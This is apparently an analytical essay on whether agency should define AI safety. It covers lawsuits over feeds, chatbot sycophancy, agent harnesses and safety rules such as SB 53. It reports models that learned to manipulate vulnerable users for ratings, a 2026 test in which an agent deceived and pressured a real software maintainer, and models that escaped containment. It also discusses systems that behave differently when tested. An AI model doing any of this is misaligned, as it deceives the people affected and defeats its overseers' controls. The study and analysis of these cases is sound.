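Lawsuits have focused on harm to individuals rather than the average effects that researchers debated. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The verdict rested on the claim that the companies had designed their services to be addictive. A judge refused to overturn it in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July.

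In August, several states took Meta to trial before a federal jury, alleging that the company designed its platforms to hook children and hid the risks to their mental health (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta heads to court in a landmark trial about kids*). Nine days later, Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion and promised stronger protections for children (PBS News, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

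Thousands of lawsuits remained. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) describes a second Los Angeles trial in October. The two plaintiffs said they had started watching YouTube as early as age three and blamed their compulsive habits on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. By the end of the month, every company but Snap had settled with them. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict anyone.

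The lawyers had a practical reason to attack features like autoplay. Section 230, a 1996 American law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so it is easier to sue a company over the design of its product than over the videos in it. The European Union had already regulated recommender systems directly through its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks these systems pose to society and to offer users a feed that doesn't rely on profiling them.

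A verdict about one heavy user is compatible with the small average effects in the experiments. Most of the experiments followed adults for a few weeks or months, while the plaintiffs were children who had used the products for years. An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations could also include serious harm to a few people, though a jury can't establish how common such harm is.

The plaintiffs in these cases didn't have to prove that a feed was an agent or had planned anything. The Los Angeles jury decided that the companies had been careless, which puts the harm in the gap between accident and misuse that earlier critics of those categories had pointed out. The cases came from parents, school districts and state attorneys general, backed by plaintiffs' lawyers and child-safety groups, rather than from people in AI safety.

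### Chatbots that flatter

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything, including bad business ideas and decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

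OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, which weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery. In tests before the launch, a small group of users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

A thumbs-up, like a click, is easy to count and measures whether a person liked something in the moment. Sycophancy doesn't need a long planning horizon, because people like flattery straight away. Carroll, who had led the work on preference shifts in recommenders, also studied chatbots that learn from such ratings over a conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated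 users. Some models learned to manipulate users for better ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else normally, which would make the problem hard for a company to spot in average results.

People also blame chatbots for harm far worse than flattery. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of them and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's words are protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility.

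These cases closely resemble the ones against social media. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that represents many of the families suing over feeds, also represented Garcia. In both kinds of case, families sued over how a company had designed its product. Lawmakers acted faster this time. Since January 2026, a California law has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

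The evidence that chatbots cause harm is not obviously stronger than the evidence that feeds do. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning. That is more than a million of its 800 million users, but the estimate doesn't measure whether ChatGPT made any of them better or worse. The experiments so far concern smaller harms. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again.

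### Why did safety researchers claim sycophancy?

Safety researchers always treated sycophancy as part of their field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), many of them at Anthropic, published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* well before OpenAI released the update it had to withdraw. They found that people, and models trained to imitate people's ratings, sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that its safety reviews would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch. Nothing similar happened with feeds, although Russell had described much the same fault in them in 2019.

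The AI safety field treated chatbots as a safety problem and recommender feeds as tools. The tool–agent distinction predicts the opposite, since a recommender with autoplay is more autonomous than an ordinary chatbot. Intent also fails to explain the difference, because no company set out to make people miserable with either product.

Shah's criterion of deliberate planning explains the difference better, because language models can handle situations that nobody planned for and recommenders mostly can't. Flattery, unlike a list of videos, also looks like something a person does for a motive. Researchers may pay more attention to a machine that seems to have intentions, as with GPT-4's insider trade.

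A more straightforward reason is that safety researchers expected the methods that produce chatbots to lead to much more powerful systems, and sycophancy was already part of their account of how that could go wrong. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), written more than a year before ChatGPT existed, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy imagined training a powerful model on human approval. One possible result was a "sycophant", which does whatever earns approval, including hiding its mistakes. When a real chatbot began to flatter people, it looked to safety researchers like an early, mild case of what they feared. A feed that made people angry did not fit that account, unless one accepted Vendrov and Nixon's guess about how much of the solution would carry over.

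It also mattered who could study and change these systems. The academics who studied the 2020 election needed Meta's cooperation to change anybody's feed. A safety researcher who wanted to fix YouTube in 2019 would have had to get a job there, which Vendrov and Nixon recommended. By contrast, anyone can question a chatbot, and the companies that make the leading chatbots employ safety researchers who can change the training.

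Both explanations would hold even if recommenders turned out to be harmless. The weak evidence that Shah complained about was a good reason for caution in 2021, but it can't explain why researchers treated feeds and chatbots differently, because they took up sycophancy before anyone had shown that it harmed users. They asked for proof that feeds caused harm, but accepted sycophancy in chatbots as a problem because it resembled a failure they already expected from more capable models.

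## How did AI agents change what the field claims?

A company can turn a chatbot into an agent without changing the model behind it by adding a "harness", which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the software that runs the model in a loop. Each time through the loop, the model gathers information, acts and observes the result. What the agent can do depends on its "action space", which consists of the tools it can use, the systems it can contact and the permissions it holds.

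Suppose a plumber asks a model to chase three unpaid invoices:

1. Without tools, the model drafts three reminders, and the plumber decides whether to send them.
2. With access to the plumber's accounts and email, the model asks to see the invoices. The harness fetches them, and the model finds that one customer has already paid. It writes two reminders, and the harness holds them until the plumber approves.
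3. If the plumber turns off the approval step, the harness sends both reminders immediately.

The model is the same in all three cases, and it does the same work in the last two. In 2012, Karnofsky contrasted reporting a plan with executing it. The plumber can now switch between the two at any time by changing a setting.

Companies and regulators have begun to define agents in this way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, treats versions with access to different tools as versions of one model. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposes reading the code that runs a model to score how much the system can affect and how closely people oversee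 it.

An approval step protects people only if they pay attention to it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, who said they watched an agent more or less closely depending on the risk, how much they trusted it, and how tired or busy they were. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the usual alternative to constant requests was to let AI guardrails decide, and that users could not always control those guardrails. Users who get tired of approving requests may therefore end up relying on one AI system to check another.

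### Four signs of agency

In 2023, when such products were new and unreliable, a group of 22 researchers tried to interest the ethics field in them. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, presented their argument at FAccT. Their co-authors included Krueger, Maharaj and Carroll, who had worked on the recommender simulations. They declined to divide systems into agents and non-agents, and instead listed four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

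- **Underspecification:** people give it a goal without specifying how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** it affects the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if someone had designed it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another or look far ahead.

Chan and colleagues used literature reviews to illustrate what makes a system more agentic. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system takes a topic and does the searching and selecting itself, so the user no longer decides which papers matter. Chan and colleagues considered many factory robots autonomous but not agentic, because they work within strict limits and affect only the product they are making.

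Chan and colleagues knew that some of their audience disliked the word "agency". Critics called the agency of AI a myth that hides the people who build it and the poorly paid workers who label its data. Chan and colleagues agreed that people remain responsible, and compared a developer to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring. They used the word because they thought it was wrong to assume that developers fully control what their systems do.

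Chan and colleagues tried to use agency to bring more harms into a field's scope, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. They were particularly concerned about harms that build up from many small decisions, and cited evidence that one rent-setting algorithm had helped raise housing costs across the United States. They also noted that Meta, YouTube and Spotify already used reinforcement learning in some of their recommender systems, and warned that if one army adopted a more agentic weapons system, it could force its rivals to do the same.

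### How much freedom do people give agents?

Chan and colleagues expected companies to deploy more agentic systems because such systems would be cheaper and more effective. They were right, but people have handed over control gradually. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default. When Anthropic studied its use in late 2025 and early 2026, people who had used it fewer than 50 times turned approval off completely in about 20% of sessions, and those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%.

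The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interpreted this as a shift from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That interpretation is reasonable, though a user who approves nothing in advance can interrupt only the mistakes they notice.

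The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier. The increase was smooth even when Anthropic released a better model, so users' trust and habits probably mattered as well as the models' ability.

Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions. Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, at 67% of actions on the most complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone reviewed the work later.

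Use of agents has continued to grow. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 and reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) nevertheless says that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Anyone sorting these products into tools and agents would have to do it session by session.

### Autonomy enters the rules

AI companies put autonomy into their safety rules before agents worked well. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, called for stronger precautions if a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed "low-level autonomous capabilities". Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, listed autonomy alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The autonomy risk was that a model could acquire resources and use them to run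 more copies of itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked "model autonomy" along with persuasion, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. All three documents treated autonomy as a danger in addition to people's misuse of a model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta version and divided model autonomy into three parts. OpenAI now tracks the ability to speed up AI research in the same way as biological and cyber threats. It put the other two parts in a category for further study:

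- "Long-range autonomy" is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human".
- "Autonomous replication and adaptation" is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and commit crimes, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative".

The second definition applies whether a model copies itself on its own initiative or because a criminal told it to.

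Under its new framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of these five criteria depends on whether the system acts alone. A recommender that slowly changed people's politics would probably not count as new, because companies could already build one in 2021, the year OpenAI gives as an example of its baseline. The list of tracked categories no longer includes persuasion.

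California's legislators gave autonomy a more decisive role in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk" from their most powerful models. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade its developer's or user's control, or act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in carrying out a cyberattack or anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

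If two thieves each used a frontier model to steal $2 billion, one directing it at every step and the other giving it the goal and leaving it unsupervised, only the second theft would fit SB 53's definition. This is the clearest example so far of the tool–agent distinction determining which harms count, though legislators wrote it rather than safety researchers. They did not apply the distinction to every harm, since a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon is covered even if it only answers questions. A likely reason for the difference is that police already know how to deal with human thieves.

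The comparison with a human criminal may also help when a program learns a tactic such as spoofing by itself and intent is hard to prove. Under SB 53, the test is what crime the conduct would have been if a human had done it, which arguably avoids the question of whether a machine can intend anything.

The EU's code guides companies on complying with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced general-purpose models. According to CSET, these companies must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They are also expected to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that early drafts put fundamental rights on the main list.

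The table shows where each document uses autonomy to decide whether a danger counts.

| Rules | Counts only if the system acts alone | Counts even if a person directs it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Long-range autonomy, studied but not tracked | Help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research |
| SB 53 | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion and theft; evading control | Expert help with weapons of mass destruction |
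| EU code | Loss of control | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation |

In places, the EU code uses a single term for threats from people and from AI models. Its definition of "insider threats" covers hostile operations by disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models. Its term "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, covers both a thief who steals the model and a model that copies itself out.

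The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents also depend on the damage, not on who or what acted. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These deadlines apply if the company's model led to the harm "directly or indirectly", so the ten-day deadline could cover a suicide after conversations with a chatbot that had no tools.

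### A test that reached real people

On July 28, 2026, staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving their systems. They had set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs an agent went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

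Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it, or about a fifth. Many of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, so that fraction doesn't show how often the model would do this elsewhere.

This looks like an accident, because nobody at AISI or Anthropic wanted to harm the software project. AISI also made design mistakes that Amodei and colleagues would have recognised in 2016. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its assignment. Nobody had explicitly told it to leave outsiders alone. But the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain its behaviour.

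The set-up also resembled misuse. AISI had deliberately asked for hacking, allowed internet access, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. A criminal who did the same things would be misusing the model. AISI's intent was different, but the software project's maintainer would have received the same messages either way.

Agency also mattered, because the agent chose to deceive people without anyone asking it to. It apparently did so to finish its assigned task, which is goal-directedness but not volition. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real. Its first analysis of how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test gave mixed results.

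An investigator who had to choose one category would miss part of the remedy. AISI responded to the design mistakes by tightening internet access, monitoring tests as they run and checking that tasks are solvable. These changes would not fix a model that is willing to deceive strangers to complete a task. In October AISI also published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, which examined why Mythos 5 had attacked the software project.

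OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a similar incident in the company's own tests. Its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Unlike AISI's agents, which had used internet access that people gave them, OpenAI's models got past a boundary that people had set. This is a problem for defining tools and agents by their permissions, because a model that can get around its permissions is a tool only while it stays within them.

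OpenAI responded by tightening permissions across its research systems and pausing its largest planned training run of that kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also began rewriting its safety framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model had met the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold for the first time. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step".

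### What the British institute dropped

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute when the British government launched it in November 2023. The government said at the time that the institute's remit ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the possibility of humanity losing control of AI. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out plans to test for discrimination, psychological harm and threats to privacy, as well as hacking and self-replication. It also suggested research on how to stop personalised assistants from trapping people in filter bubbles.

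On February 14, 2025, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, to study the criminal misuse of AI.

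Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other parts of the department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme. The countries at Bletchley had justified their narrower focus in much the same way. Kyle also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, so the danger of autonomous AI stayed within the institute's remit.

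The government based this decision on security and severity, and the distinction between tools and agents played no visible part in it. The government gave responsibility for bias to others, so the institute would not focus on an agent that rejected tenants because of their ethnicity, even though that agent would be acting alone. One of the institute's main concerns would be criminals using AI as a tool, such as a chatbot that helps them write fraudulent emails.

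Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the new name mostly described existing work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was nonetheless "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, the security executive Chris Sestito warned that rigid definitions could backfire because problems of bias and dangerous content are hard to separate.

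The AI safety field was concerned about cybercrime before agents could commit it alone. OpenAI's first framework tracked cyberattacks, and the British institute's first plans mentioned helping cybercriminals as a danger to test for. Agents made the concern more urgent by reducing the skill and time needed for an attack.

### Two ways to limit agency

In February 2025 researchers from both fields called for limits on AI agents. Margaret Mitchell, known for work on bias and transparency in machine learning, and three colleagues at Hugging Face wrote *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argued that the more control people give a system, the more risks people face. They defined a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run new code without being confined to steps a developer has laid out. They worried about effects on privacy, safety, security and truthfulness,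 and favoured systems that leave people some control. They cited a 1980 incident in which American computers wrongly reported a large Soviet missile attack and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems.

The same month, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They feared that companies would build agents more capable than people and lose control of them. As an alternative, they proposed a "Scientist AI", which would try to explain the world instead of acting in it. It would develop theories from data and answer questions with probabilities, so it could admit uncertainty instead of telling people what they wanted to hear. It could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. Later that year, Bengio founded a non-profit,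 LawZero, to develop the idea.

These proposals address different parts of an agent. Mitchell and colleagues worried mainly about how much people let a system do, so an approval step partly meets their objection. Bengio and colleagues also wanted to change what training produces, because a model that has acquired goals could pursue them through its answers, even without tools. In the plumber's case, the first approach would keep a person in charge of sending the reminders, while the second would also involve checking whether the model had its own reasons for wording them as it did. Karnofsky and Bostrom had differed in a similar way, with Karnofsky focusing on oversight and Bostrom on goal-directedness.

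Both approaches are easy to undo. The plumber can switch approval off, and a developer could put a Scientist AI inside a loop like Tallinn's "master" program. Bengio's plan therefore needs both a way to build such a system and rules about what people may connect it to. The plan also has a commercial cost, because Gwern's argument about the disadvantage of waiting for a human applies to any company that chooses the slower product.

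Anthony Aguirre's March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* argued that AI is most dangerous when one system combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and that governments should prevent companies from building such a system. They could do this by limiting computing power and making developers of the riskiest systems strictly liable for harm. Developers could still make powerful "tool AI" as long as it was weak in at least one of the three respects. This would allow a self-driving car, which is autonomous but has only one job. It would presumably also allow a specialised killer drone, so Aguirre would still need the separate weapons treaty he had campaigned for.

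By late 2026 even OpenAI, a leading maker of agents, was calling for limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for restricting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". This limit on ability would restrict a very capable oracle as well as an agent.

### Did weapons, feeds and trading benefit?

The new rules did little to address autonomous weapons. SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. If the Pentagon used a frontier model to choose targets without human approval and killed 60 people in a lawful operation, the deaths would not count. The British institute works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, but Kyle described that work as assessing what advanced AI can contribute to dangerous science. AI Now, a research institute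 that often criticises the industry, saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon did more to connect agents with weapons than any of these rules.

Manipulation received more attention, but mainly when a chatbot might do it. The EU's code makes companies assess the risk of harmful manipulation by their general-purpose models, while recommender systems remain under a different law, the Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to show how it meets its legal obligations, covers harmful manipulation. The law thus led OpenAI to return to a subject close to persuasion, which it had stopped tracking a year earlier. AISI also still studies how AI could influence people's views, but it studies advanced models, not the systems that order people's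 feeds.

These rules all cover the same kind of model, distinguished more by its generality than by its agency. SB 53, for example, applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and designed for a wide range of tasks. That leaves out a drone's targeting software, a typical trading program and a video recommender, however autonomously they act.

The field returned to trading because general-purpose models started doing it. Anthropic found that a group of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit was among the most autonomous uses in its data. Claude rated their autonomy at 7.7 out of 10 but their risk at only 2.2, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Claude rated one action at a time, which is a poor way to look for the kind of danger that regulators found in the 2010 Flash Crash, when almost any single order would have looked harmless.

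## Should agency decide what counts as AI safety?

California's SB 53 can count harm from crimes such as theft as catastrophic only if the model acted without meaningful human supervision. Such a rule makes sense only if systems that act on their own create a problem that other dangerous technology does not.

### Systems that can work against a test

Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described such a problem in *What failure looks like* (2019). Training searches through a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well too, because doing what its trainers reward is a good way to get more influence. If the trainers favour systems that seem nice, an influence-seeking system has a reason to seem nice. Christiano thought it very plausible that training would produce such systems by default, but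 didn't know how often. One reassuring possibility was that a system would learn to do roughly the right thing before it became sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

Engineers' usual way of measuring reliability doesn't work for a system that can recognize tests and has a reason to behave differently in them. Suppose a machine passes 10,000 independent tests without failing. If its true failure rate were 0.03%, the chance of that result would be 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The engineers can therefore be fairly confident that the machine fails less than 0.03% of the time, provided it behaves in use as it did in the tests. A brake pad can't tell a test track from a motorway, but a system that can recognize tests could pass all 10,000 and then fail on its first day in use.

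The incidents of 2026 showed parts of this problem. OpenAI's models got past their containment controls, and the British institute could not be certain when its agent understood that its targets were real. Finding hidden goals, or keeping a system from resisting correction, requires methods that are not needed to make a brake pad safe. This is a good reason to have specialists in such systems, but a much weaker reason to define which harms count by what those specialists study. Doctors still treat a broken leg as a medical problem even though infectious diseases need their own specialists.

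### Harm with no agent at fault

Christiano also described a disaster that needs no influence-seeking system. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly. A political campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but that method won't show Bob whether he should. Christiano expected institutions to get better at improving their measured results at the public's expense. A police force, for example, might reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding its failures. People would correct the worst cases for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to follow. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. A feed that maximises clicks has much the same fault on a smaller scale.

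Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted researchers to look beyond individual systems. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone can lead, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Someone who wants to keep one member out of the restaurant may find it easier to change the group's plan than that person's mind.

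Critch's main story begins with software that advises managers on how to make more money:

1. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly, and companies that automate less fall behind.
2. Automated companies trade more and more with one another, and sell people a great many cheap goods.
3. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, but can hardly show that consumers are worse off.
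4. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until humanity dies out.

Critch then retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that keep up by automating themselves. The story ends the same way each time because competition to produce more drives it, no matter who takes each step. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, recommended looking at the structure of the market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, before what particular firms do.

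At the start of this story, the software only makes recommendations, so it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. A field that studied only agents would not study it until the managers had handed over control, when companies already depended on the software and would find it harder to give up.

Christiano disagreed with Critch about the remedy. A program might keep a company's board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants. Christiano considered this a central example of the misalignment researchers were already trying to prevent, so he thought aligning each program better with its owner would stop most of what happens in the story. Critch thought people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure, because a company that held back would lose to one that didn't. But both regarded the outcome as a matter for AI safety, even though no single machine or person had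 caused it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) sided with Critch on this point, arguing that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. Their co-authors include David Krueger, who had led the experiments on hidden incentives in recommenders. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70%. (The figures overlap, since workers spend their wages.) A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to listen to them. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits, it would have much less reason to.

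Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to make losses in another harder to reverse. Voters might try to protect human jobs, for instance, but companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. People might keep a comfortable income for a long time and still lose their say in what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI companies would outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues mention product recommendations and trading among the decisions people have already begun to hand to software. In their account, the feeds and trading programs that safety researchers mostly left to others are thus early steps towards an existential catastrophe.

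Such forecasts may underestimate how hard people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow things down, such as political movements against AI. Fear of advanced AI could also cause upheaval before the AI arrives, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they think people would become less able to resist as they lost economic power.

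Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. But it doesn't support using agency to decide what counts as AI safety, because it is about how groups of people behave, not whether a machine has its own goals.

Agency still matters in these stories, since most of the AI in them ends up acting with little supervision. But the stories don't depend on a machine rebelling. So even a researcher who cares only about human extinction has a reason to study more than disobedient agents.

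### Accidents when every part works

Safety engineers learned from disasters in other industries to look for causes beyond faulty parts. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply those lessons to AI. Their title combines AUC, a common score for a model's performance, with *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on a car industry that blamed crashes on reckless drivers. They draw on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who run it. In this view, an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification.

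Their AI example is a model that helped decide which American patients should get extra care. Its developers measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past treatment. Suppose two people are equally ill, but hospitals have spent $10,000 on one and only $6,000 on the other because the second person found it harder to get treatment. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rank the second person as less in need of help. In the United States that person is more likely to be Black, and the real model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not notice that this measure would cause it. Making the model more accurate would only have made it better at predicting unequal spending.

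Many familiar AI safety methods test or improve the model in isolation. Kroll and colleagues say these include alignment and red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour). Following the researcher Roel Dobbe, they argue that many of these methods rest on confusing safety with making a product work better, and shift responsibility to front-line developers or customers.

Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), written for the AI Now Institute. They argue that engineers first need to know what a system is for and how much risk society will accept from it. For example, Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers can then set targets for particular safety functions. The strictest level on one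 industrial scale allows no more than one failure in every 10,000 times a function is needed.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of replacing such numbers with vague assurances, for example that a model won't autonomously undermine the company's safety measures. They also argue that alignment research confuses a system's intent with its safety. A system that obeys its owners can still be hazardous because of what they want it to do. They would hold software that advises commanders to the same kind of standard as an autonomous weapon. By that standard, the Pentagon's use of Claude to plan operations would need as careful an assessment as the fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support.

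This is a strong argument against sorting harms by whether the machine acted alone. The hospital model only gave advice, and an approval step would not have helped patients if the doctors trusted its ranking. But Kroll and colleagues also draw a boundary when they reject questions about risk "from AI" in itself, or from future inventions. By 2026, some of the behaviour safety researchers had feared had already occurred, as when an agent deceived a stranger to finish its task. An engineer measuring how often such a system fails needs to know whether it behaves differently when tested. Leveson's approach gives that engineer a reason to work with people who study hidden goals rather than dismiss them.

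### Who disappears behind the model?

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described the problem of "many hands" in computing. When many people contribute to a result, it becomes hard to say who is responsible. With the biased loan model, one team may have chosen the data, another may have set the score an applicant needed, and a manager may have approved the launch. Each can blame the others or the computer. Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer as a separate barrier to accountability.

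When an automated system fails, the blame sometimes falls on the nearest person, whom M. C. Elish called a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, an operator with little control over the system can absorb the blame for its failure and protect its reputation. A bank would be using a loan officer as a crumple zone if it gave its officers 30 seconds to check each of a model's decisions, then sacked one of them for approving discriminatory refusals.

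Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, reverses the idea. When people say that a model has "gone rogue", the model absorbs the blame and protects the people behind it, at least in public explanations if not in law. Singhal traces a model's conduct mainly to four sources:

- the data that people wrote and collected
- the rankings that taught the model which answers people prefer
- the written principles that its developer gave it
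- the thresholds at which the developer adds safeguards

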